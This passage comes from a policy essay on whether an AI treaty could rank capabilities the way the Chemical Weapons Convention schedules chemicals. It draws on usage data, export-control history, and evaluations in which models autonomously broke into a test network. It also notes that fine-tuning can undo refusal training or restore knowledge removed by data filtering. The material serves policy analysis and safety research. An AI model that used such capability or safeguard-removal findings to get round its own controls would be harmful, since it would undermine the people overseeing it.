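A treaty on AI could copy the general purpose criterion and ban the use of any AI system for certain ends, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers. This would cover new models without any change to the text. It would also handle widespread legitimate use much better than a schedule does, because programmers and vaccine researchers would remain free to work. Some AI laws already regulate particular uses, but they usually name the uses they restrict, while the Convention names those it allows.

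Governments could use a purpose rule to sort individual uses of an AI model into legal and illegal ones, but not to place the model itself in a tier. A cylinder of chlorine usually has one owner, who has one purpose for it at a time, whereas a hosted model may serve millions of people at once, a few of whom may be criminals.

Intent would also be harder to prove with AI capabilities than with chemicals. The amount of a chemical is often good evidence of what it is for, as with the fifty tonnes of nerve agent supposedly kept for testing masks. AI capabilities have no obvious equivalent to this amount. A security team and a criminal gang may need the same answer from the same model, and asking for it doesn't use up any of the capability. A user's other requests may suggest what they intend, but a developer can see those requests only if it hosts the model.

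The Convention bans developing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them, so a government can act before an attack if it has evidence of a plan. But without declarations or inspections, it may have no reason to look for that evidence. The finding on Douma took almost five years. That finding may still help to punish those responsible and deter others, but a similar delay would matter much more if a single misuse of AI could do far greater damage.

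The regime for other chemical production facilities is a better precedent for early warning, because owners have to declare a plant based on what it could make, whatever they intend to make. The AI equivalent would be a register of large data centres or of the companies that train frontier models, similar to the compute registers in the treaty plans described earlier. It would show governments where new capabilities were likely to appear. The register would be much less useful once a developer had published a model's weights, since copies could then run on computers too small to register.

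A rule based on purpose also does not cover accidents. If a train carrying chlorine derails and the gas kills people nearby, nobody has used a chemical weapon, and the accident falls under safety law. An autonomous AI system could likewise cause serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. A treaty that banned only harmful purposes would not apply, however dangerous the system was.

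## Why does the ranking fail for general-purpose AI capabilities?

The chemical ranking works as long as the deadliest chemicals are also the least useful. Code generation, biology knowledge and autonomy are both hazardous and useful, so the legitimate-use criterion would put all three in the same, least restricted tier.

### Three meanings of widespread legitimate use

People who say that a capability has widespread legitimate use may be referring to its reach (the number of people who use it), its harmless share (the fraction of its uses that hurt nobody), or the loss from restriction (what people would lose if a treaty limited it).

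Chemicals show why the difference between harmless share and reach matters. Sarin has a high harmless share, because the few laboratories that may lawfully hold it use it for work such as testing gas masks, but that is no reason to move it to a lighter schedule. Mechlorethamine, a cancer drug in Schedule 1, has little reach, yet a ban would hurt the patients who need it. CWC members look mainly at tonnage, a measure of reach, and treat it as a rough guide to how much a restriction would harm legitimate users.

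By mid-2025, more than 700 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT each week and sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users by August 2026. Gizmodo reported that only 4.2 per cent of messages in 2025 concerned computer programming, but at 2.5 billion messages a day that is still about 100 million.

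Programming makes up a much larger share of the use of Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic found that coding made up roughly a third of Claude use worldwide and more than half in India. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classed 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations as computer and mathematical tasks. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) put the share at roughly 30 per cent, although computer and mathematical jobs make up only 4 per cent of US employment.

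The gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI's regular release of usage figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex (an agent is a model set up to carry out tasks by itself). OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably underrepresent technical work. People who use coding agents tend to use them a lot, and Anthropic reports an average of 20 hours a week for users of its own agent, Claude Code.

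Fewer people use AI for advanced science. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counted roughly 1.3 million weekly users, who sent an average of 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, nearly 50 per cent more than a year earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), this category includes graduate and research-level mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as biology. ChatGPT users sent nearly ninety times as many messages about programming, if the mid-2025 figures are comparable.

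Much of this scientific use has little to do with dangerous knowledge. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. For *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Anthropic studied 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of those in Claude and 48.1 per cent in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). These figures show that biologists and other scientists rely on AI, but not how many of them need a model that can explain how to make a virus more infectious.

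The harmless share is much harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic sort conversations by topic, by occupation and by whether they are for work, study or personal life. A criminal's request for a script that scans a network for weak points would look like ordinary programming in all of these categories. The harmless share is almost certainly very high, but even if 99.999 per cent of ChatGPT's daily messages in mid-2025 were harmless, 25,000 a day were not. Counting messages also gives a dinner recipe the same weight as the missing step in making a pathogen. Hosted models refuse many harmful requests, so some people who want that kind of help will turn to open-weight models, whose use nobody can fully count.

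Treaty negotiators should give the most weight to what legitimate users would lose under restrictions, but the evidence for that loss comes mainly from people's own estimates. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists for Google. Nearly half used some form of AI every day, and they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week. Saving time doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, since the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

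The most detailed evidence on autonomy comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Staff produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative as they adopted the tools. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, which suggests how much time a rule requiring human review of all AI output would take. Anthropic uses its own product unusually heavily, so most firms would lose less under such a rule.

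The harm a restriction does to legitimate users also depends on what they could use instead. A programmer who loses access to one model can easily switch to another, but would have no such alternative if a treaty restricted code generation in every model.

### The chemical rule as arithmetic

To illustrate the failure, suppose officials score each item from 0 to 10 for hazard (h) and for permitted use (u). They then subtract u from h, so more permitted use lowers the result. Items with a result of 6 or more go in Tier 1, which has the strictest duties. Those above 0 but below 6 go in Tier 2, and those at 0 or below go in Tier 3.

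The scores below are invented. The CWC has no such formula, but this one places the four chemicals in their real schedules.

| Item | Hazard h | Permitted use u | h − u | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Thiodiglycol | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Phosgene | 7 | 9 | −2 | 3 |
| Triethanolamine | 4 | 9 | −5 | 3 |
| Code generation | 8 | 10 | −2 | 3 |
| Biology knowledge | 9 | 10 | −1 | 3 |
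| Autonomy | 7 | 10 | −3 | 3 |

Permitted use separates the chemicals well because their scores range from 0 to 9. All three AI capabilities have a u of 10, so subtracting u leaves them in the same order as ranking them by h alone.

The rule also puts them all in the wrong tier. Since h cannot exceed 10, any capability with a u of 10 falls in Tier 3, even if it is as hazardous as sarin. Biology knowledge, with a hazard of 9, gets lighter duties than thiodiglycol, an ink solvent with a hazard of 5. Phosgene is a milder example of a more hazardous item getting lighter duties.

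All three capabilities get the top score for use, even though programming is much more common than advanced science, because the test in the Convention's guidelines is only whether industry makes a chemical in large commercial quantities. A capability with hundreds of thousands of weekly users would surely pass any comparable test. A finer scale could change the ranking. If biology knowledge had a u of 7, for example, its result would be 2 and it would move up to Tier 2. But a finer scale would rank capabilities by popularity, so if it correctly put biology above code, that would be a coincidence.

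A popularity ranking would also shift over time. If scientific use kept growing at nearly 50 per cent a year, biology knowledge would move towards lighter controls without becoming any safer. It would probably become more dangerous, because better models attract more users and can also do more harm. The tier would depend on whether use or potential harm rose faster as models improved. Phosgene is different, because producing more of it does not make the molecule any deadlier.

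### Degrees, shared models and copies

The Convention's ranking depends on officials being able to identify an item and measure how much of it someone has. They can determine whether a molecule is sarin, but AI capabilities come in degrees. If one model finds simple software flaws and its successor finds harder ones, a treaty would have to draw a line somewhere between them.

Testers can measure such differences, but what they find depends on how thoroughly they look. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that developers can expect a new model to be better in general without knowing how much better it will be in a particular field. They have to discover its capabilities through tests and experiments. A developer can then change those capabilities by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on specialised data at a much lower cost than the original training. An inspector's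 finding could therefore soon be out of date.

Autonomy depends partly on software outside the model. Anthropic rates the autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Among conversations with Sonnet-class models, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher than those in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. People also give instructions differently in Claude Code. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session takes a single prompt. An official who tested only the model would not know how much autonomy its users were giving it.

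A government can restrict phosgene without restricting triethanolamine, but several AI capabilities can also share one model. Officials would probably rate the model's hazard, H, by its most dangerous capability, so H would be the largest of the individual h values. The model's total permitted use, U, would be at least as high as that of its most popular capability. Under the chemical rule, a developer could then move a model with dangerous biology knowledge into a lighter tier just by making it better at programming.

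Quantity is no easier to define. Each tonne of nerve agent has to be manufactured, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Hickey adds that the weights fit in files small enough to move or steal without easy detection. Even an enforceable limit on the number of copies would do little to restrict use, since one copy running on enough computers can serve a whole country.

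### Why widespread use makes inspection harder

Widespread use makes AI capabilities hard to sort, and it also makes it harder for states to check that others are obeying whatever rule they agree on. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that states' success in limiting a dual-use technology depends heavily on two of its properties.

Distinguishability is how easily one state can tell another's military use of a technology from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look different, are made differently and appear in different places, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors need closer access.

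Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology does many jobs and each extra unit is cheap. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the state that allows them, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see much else. A visit to a drone factory, for example, could expose the design of commercial drones and show how many military ones the country could build in a war.

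The two properties give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe tested their predictions on 24 military technologies. They counted some technologies more than once because their properties had changed over time, which made 29 episodes.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects (2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970) | Intrusive inspection needed, but states can accept it (6 episodes, such as nuclear technology) |
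| **High integration** | Limited inspection, or monitoring by national intelligence (16 episodes, such as warships) | "Dead zone", where most agreements fail (5 episodes, such as cyber weapons) |

They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. This result is less decisive than it sounds because they coded the episodes themselves, and their strong cases include motor vehicles, for which their table records no agreement but also no attempt at one.

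Technologies that moved from one combination to another are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The talks failed largely because the Americans wanted inspections that the Soviets refused. The Americans wanted them because military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s military missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had grown larger, and the two countries reached agreements without on-site inspection.

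Space technology, by contrast, became harder to sort into military and civilian uses. Early satellites were specialised and easy to identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it, and both armies and shipping firms came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle included among the banned systems, and the Americans refused. The Reagan administration argued in a 1984 report that inspections could expose sensitive information and put civilian uses at risk. Worsening relations contributed to the failure but don't fully explain it. The first round had stalled over verification before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the same two governments signed an agreement on missiles in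 June 1979.

Chemicals are an important case for AI because they show that widespread civilian use doesn't rule out a treaty, even one with intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemicals as hard to distinguish, with many civilian uses but a small military role. They explain the treaty's success by the small military role, since an inspector at a chemical plant learns little about an army's other weapons. But they give biology since 1953 the same ratings and put it in the dead zone, where its treaty has no system of verification. Their two properties alone therefore don't explain why only the chemical treaty has one.

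AI was not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict it will fall in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike, with any difference hidden in the code. They also expect AI to spread through both armed forces and the economy, so a state that opened its systems to inspectors would risk exposing both weapons and trade secrets. On their account, chemical inspections were acceptable because chemicals had only a small military role, which is not true of AI. They suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, but accept that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

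The prediction is plausible, but it concerns limits on what states do with military AI. A treaty on AI capabilities would also have to deal with criminals and accidents, and rivals might accept inspections aimed at those risks more readily than inspections of their armed forces.

### Foundation models and computing hardware

*The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey wrote at OpenAI, applies the same two properties to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. These models make a country's civilian economy more productive and also strengthen its armed forces. States therefore have good reason to adopt them everywhere, which makes it hard for each state to judge what the others intend.

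Vaynman and Volpe rate the distinguishability of a technology as a whole, meaning how easily its military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones, whereas Hickey looks at each stage of an AI system's development. Distinguishability is very low for algorithms, low for training data, and low to medium for computing power, though a developer's aims are easier to infer from the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning. It is high only for physical military equipment, such as missile launchers. Distinguishability also falls as a model becomes more general, since a model that helps doctors make diagnoses could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield.

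Hickey illustrates this with Aegis, an American missile defence system designed to stop short- and medium-range missiles. Because it would do little against Russia's longer-range weapons, the United States could deploy it against Iran without greatly alarming Moscow. A general model that learned to track medium-range missiles might also learn to track long-range ones, so a government could no longer point to the system's limits as proof of its intentions. Hickey concedes that a real system would still need different interceptors for long-range missiles, so the hardware would still give some evidence of intent.

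Negotiators who ranked capabilities would thus work at a stage where civilian and military uses are especially hard to separate. This is one reason for the interest in computing hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, along with power and cooling that may be visible from satellites. Hickey notes that only one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so their buyers are relatively easy to trace.

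The essay *Proving the Negative* makes a heavily qualified case for hardware in 2026. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A large cluster of chips is an industrial site, so it is easier to find than a biological weapons programme. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and military projects, so an outsider can detect a large run more easily than they can determine its purpose.

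Closer inspection would bring back the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. To check a run, inspectors might ask how the chips are connected and how heavily the laboratory uses them. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers and how the laboratory organises its most valuable work. Daley expects a vicious circle in which states share less data because they fear spying, and their rivals become less certain and demand more. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also lets a rival infer more from the same records.

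Daley calls training compute "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". A developer can sometimes get new abilities from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, with no new training run to declare. An alarm also comes too late if someone has already trained and copied the model. Computing hardware is easier to monitor than capabilities, but monitoring it does not show which capabilities belong in which tier.

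### Could negotiators give legitimate use less weight?

A defender of the chemical approach can reply that it doesn't have to be applied as mechanically as the formula implies. The Convention's criteria are only factors to weigh, so HN2 could be placed in Schedule 1 despite its use as a cancer drug. AI negotiators could likewise put code generation in a strict tier while acknowledging that it is useful everywhere.

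To test this reply with the formula, suppose officials count only a fifth of the permitted-use score, making the result h − 0.2u. Sarin stays at 10. Biology knowledge rises to 7 and code generation to 6, putting both in Tier 1, while autonomy rises to 5, putting it in Tier 2. Phosgene and triethanolamine also move up to Tier 2, but an AI treaty could use its own weights without changing those for chemicals. The order now follows hazard much more closely, so the defender is right that discretion can correct the inversion.

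The ranking fails when negotiators attach duties to it. CWC members could impose the Schedule 1 duties on HN2 because hospitals need so little of it that a small exemption covers them. Nearly everyone who uses code generation is a legitimate user, so an exemption large enough for all of them would leave hardly anything under control. Changing the weight on u doesn't solve this, because a high weight gives dangerous capabilities light duties, while a low weight subjects millions of harmless users to rules designed for nerve agents.

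Discretion also makes agreement harder in practice. Governments with large AI industries would stress legitimate use, others would stress hazard, and guidelines that don't specify how much weight each factor gets would not settle the argument. CWC members went more than twenty years without changing their schedules, but AI negotiators would face a new generation of models every few months.

An AI treaty could avoid these mistakes by giving its top tier different duties. Developers in that tier might have to test their models, report the results and protect the weights from theft, while the public went on using the models. Legitimate use would then help decide the duties but no longer the tier. This is a sensible way to save the idea of an annex, but it gives up the feature of the chemical ranking that negotiators set out to copy. They would need another way to sort capabilities, or descriptions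 narrow enough that the listed items had few legitimate uses.

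## Can a capability be described narrowly enough to have few legitimate uses?

Negotiators could list "designing a more transmissible virus" instead of biology knowledge. Vast numbers of people use AI to learn about biology, but very few have a lawful reason to make a virus spread more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule would then put this capability in the strictest tier, alongside sarin.

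A narrow description can succeed only if it doesn't cover ordinary work and developers can restrict the listed capability without damaging the useful ones around it. Governments tried to write such a description for hacking tools and spent four years correcting it.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which had 41 members in the mid-2010s, coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the aim was to make it harder for bad actors to get technology for cyberattacks or surveillance.

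To count as intrusion software, a program had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or to defeat a device's defences. It also had to extract or change data, or alter how another program normally ran so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The members excluded some common tools by name, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

The members controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technical know-how for developing intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself, which would have covered every sample of malicious code that researchers exchange. The list therefore included a spyware company's control console but not the spyware on a victim's phone.

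Even this careful wording covered a lot of defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it is real by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The exploit defeats the program's defences and makes the program run outside instructions, so it fits the definition. Explaining to a foreign software maker how the exploit worked could then count as exporting controlled know-how. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their own networks, and the testers' software generates and delivers exploits much as a criminal's would.

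In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US agency in charge of these export controls, published a draft rule to put the 2013 text into American law. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada and would have to explain their product's technical capabilities in a letter, according to the official summary quoted by Visual Compliance (2015), which sells export-screening software. The law-firm alert *Commerce Department Proposes Expansive New Rule on Cybersecurity Items* (2015) noted that some of these products had previously been at the lowest level of control. The Bureau also planned to refuse most licence applications for products that contained or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

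Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the Bureau that the language was "overbroad, vague" and would directly affect his research, and that the Bureau's FAQ had resolved neither problem. Google warned of "a significant negative impact on the open security research community", as Military Embedded Systems reported, and said the rule would also make it harder to defend its own users. The journalist Karen Epper Hoffman wrote that few issues had so united security researchers, the people who respond to attacks and American lawmakers.

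Software companies had a commercial interest in fewer licences, but their main objection follows from the definition, because an exploit works the same way whoever writes it.

The United States never put the draft into force. It asked the other members to reopen the text, failed to get what it wanted in 2016, and won changes in December 2017. The members narrowed the phrase about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and excluded ordinary software updates that a device's owner has authorised. The American version of the control took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

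The change to "command and control" made the technical description narrower, although teams that simulate attacks also use such consoles. The exemption for disclosure instead depends on who receives an exploit and why. A researcher may send an exploit to the company that can fix the flaw, but cannot freely send the same exploit to a foreign buyer who wants to use it. The members had to add this rule about use because they could not describe the technology narrowly enough.

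Wassenaar's phrase "specially designed" would cause another problem in an AI treaty. It fits a spyware console, which is built for a single purpose. A frontier model that can write the same exploits was not specially designed to do so, so a control copied from Wassenaar would probably miss it. Without the phrase, the control would cover every capable coding model.

### Attack and defence in frontier models

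OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing severe risks, describes dangerous cyber capability narrowly. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

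The description leaves out nearly all programming, and at least two models now seem to fit it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The Institute spent five months building the network with a security firm, SpecterOps. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

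| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the Institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The Institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level.

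The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. No human defenders were watching the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder who needed 15 hours. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. Even so, the test shows that an expert body can check a narrow description of a cyber capability, which is one of the things a treaty annex would need.

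It is harder to show that the capability has few legitimate uses. The people who protect a network need to know how an attacker could get in, and a model that can find a route without human help can tell them. Each narrower description of the skill still has legitimate users until the last one:

| Description | Who has a legitimate need for it |
|---|---|
| Writes and repairs code | Almost every software developer |
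| Finds security flaws in code | Developers, software testers |
| Builds working exploits for unknown flaws | Software makers checking how serious a flaw is, security researchers |
| Breaks into a hardened network without human help | Penetration testers working for the network's owner |
| Breaks into a network without its owner's permission | Almost nobody outside police and intelligence agencies |

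The last description has few legitimate uses, but it describes a use of the model, not a capability.

Defenders are already benefiting from AI. In November 2026, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Major software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. These figures don't show how many of the flaws AI found, but banning the use of AI to find flaws would probably leave more of them unfixed.

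Attackers and defenders do not benefit equally, though. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (quoted in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt has little consequence. Defenders act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they want to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step.

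Chismon's argument is a good reason to expect attackers to gain more once software is in use, but it applies less to finding flaws before release. A software company can attack a test copy of its own product, where it gets the same clear signal a criminal would, without breaking anything customers depend on. A treaty that restricted the skill for everyone would also remove this advantage.

A rule limited to the Critical level would also do little about many current attacks. In September the NCSC had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. By late November it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software originally designed for red teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker. They combined it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold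 access to hosted ones, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The rule would not have covered those open-weight models unless they too had reached the Critical level.

### Finding weaknesses in encryption

Far fewer people need an AI model that can break encryption than one that can find bugs in software. The legitimate users are mainly cryptographers, standards agencies and makers of security products. A strict rule would therefore affect few legitimate users, but the events of 2026 show why even those few matter.

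Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks that the company's researchers found in July using its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. The other targets a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The simplified version has seven rounds of scrambling, while full AES-128 has ten. Neither attack affects any system in use.

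HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose methods that quantum computers could not break. Such research could expose weak designs before they become standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model's work on HAWK took about 60 hours. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this kind of research, because the world is already replacing its old encryption. He added the condition that AI must not defeat all the mathematical problems the replacements rely on.

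Later findings concerned encryption already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's new post-quantum standards were not affected.

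The US government had tried to slow this work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics. They had not broken encryption in general but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the results. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

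A pause leaves less sensitive work for a spy to steal. But the companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, replied that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also argued that people trust an encryption system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. The findings gave the companies more reason to hurry, and they now plan to finish moving to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

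Both arguments have force, but they apply to different parts of the work. Publishing a method for breaking encryption that banks still use would immediately help attackers, whereas telling the banks to replace that encryption would not. The companies have restricted access to their findings and are withholding their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography". The words "widely used" are a useful limit because they would still allow work on a candidate such as HAWK, which nobody relies on yet.

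A treaty could use this wording to define a duty for companies with hosted models. A few approved teams could continue the forbidden work, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country make small amounts of nerve agent at an approved site. A user might still split an attack into steps that each look like ordinary algebra, and a filter strict enough to stop that would also block mathematicians. The developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the ability itself, which seems to come from the model's general skill in mathematics.

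### Viruses and specialised biology tools

Even fewer people have a legitimate reason to make a virus spread more easily between people. Some virologists do this to learn which mutations public health agencies should watch for, but most biologists never do. Negotiators would still have to word a ban carefully. A ban on "making viruses better at entering cells" would cover gene therapists, who redesign the shells of harmless viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells more efficiently. Negotiators could avoid this by banning "making a virus spread more easily between people" instead.

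Scientists do much of this design work with specialised AI tools that predict the shape of a protein or propose a new genetic sequence. Such tools are easier to list than a general model because each does only a few things. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from the research institute RAND Europe and the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, scored 57 leading tools by how far their capabilities could help someone misuse biology. It then sorted the tools into colour-coded groups and placed 13 of them, or 23 per cent, in the red group, which needs attention most urgently.

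The index is close to what a treaty schedule for AI might look like, and its results are encouraging because most of the tools fell outside the top group. Negotiators could put strict duties on the 13 red tools without restricting the other 44, or the chatbots that students use for homework. The red tools have legitimate users, but mostly scientists at institutions that a government can identify and license. However, the scores are expert judgements about potential misuse, and a new version of a tool could quickly make its score out of date.

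A more serious problem is that about 62 per cent of the red tools were already fully open, so a licence requirement would work only for later versions.

### Removing knowledge before training

Developers of general models need a way to remove the listed item without removing the rest of a model's knowledge of biology. Training a model to refuse is not enough if its weights are public, because users can often undo that training. Developers can instead remove the hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

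O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used a keyword list to find documents that might contain dangerous biology, then a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

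The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models withstood far more of this fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training.

This is the best evidence that a narrow item can be separated from a general model with little loss of other abilities, but it has limits. In the study, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The study found no side effects on unrelated abilities, but a vaccine researcher whose work is close to the removed material might notice a larger loss. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the science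 that remained.

Evidence from Evo 2, a specialised model trained on genetic sequences, is less reassuring. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it recovered some of the missing ability, even for viruses not among the 110. Filtering training data makes misuse slower and more expensive, but cannot stop someone who has both the model and the missing data.

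Filtering training data also works better for removing facts than skills. A developer can remove papers on how particular pathogens spread and keep most of biology. The developer can also remove tutorials on writing exploits, but a model that understands programs well enough to repair them will probably still be able to find their flaws. Removing that understanding would make the model worse at programming.

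### Weighing misuse against use

Restricting a capability usually reduces legitimate use as well as harmful use. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between the two the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think a restriction is warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way.

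They ask about other measures because a person who wants to cause harm has to complete several steps, which they call the Misuse Chain, and governments can intervene at any of them. For instance, someone with the design for a dangerous virus still has to make it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders before filling them. If such checks worked perfectly, there would be less need to restrict the AI model.

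Narrower wording does not always help, as simple arithmetic shows. Let M be the yearly harm from misuse without a rule, and a the share of it that the rule prevents. Let B be the yearly benefit from legitimate use, and b the share of it that the rule destroys. The rule is worth having if aM − bB is above zero. The numbers below are invented.

| Rule | M | a | B | b | aM − bB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
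| No virus design | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 45 |
| No exploit development | 100 | 0.3 | 200 | 0.6 | −90 |
| The same, worded more narrowly | 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.1 | −10 |

The virus rule succeeds even though it ends all legitimate use, because that use had little value. Narrowing the rule on exploits protects most defenders but lets more attackers get around it, so the result improves without becoming positive. For cyber capabilities, B also includes the attacks that defenders prevent, so a bad rule does part of its harm by allowing more attacks to succeed.

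If attackers had no open-weight model to turn to, the narrow rule for exploits might prevent 80 per cent of misuse instead of 10, which would raise the result from −10 to 60. This is the strongest argument for temporarily restricting the most capable hosted models, especially if developers can give vetted defenders fuller access. The advantage would last only until open-weight models matched the hosted ones.

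Virus design meets Anderljung and Hazell's conditions best. The possible harm is very high, checks on DNA orders are not a complete defence, and developers can aim restrictions at specialised tools and specific knowledge. Researchers use uplift trials to study the separate question of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. Attacks on widely used encryption come second. The legitimate users are few enough to license, but the skill is hard to separate from mathematics. Exploit development fails the targeting condition because attackers and defenders both often need the same skill.

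A treaty could list certain biological design tools and certain knowledge about pathogens, but it would have to word the duties for general models carefully. If it restricted a whole frontier model because the model could do one listed thing, millions of programmers and students would lose access because of an ability they never use. The treaty should instead require the developer to remove or block the listed ability and to show that this has worked.

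## Does marginal uplift rank capabilities better?

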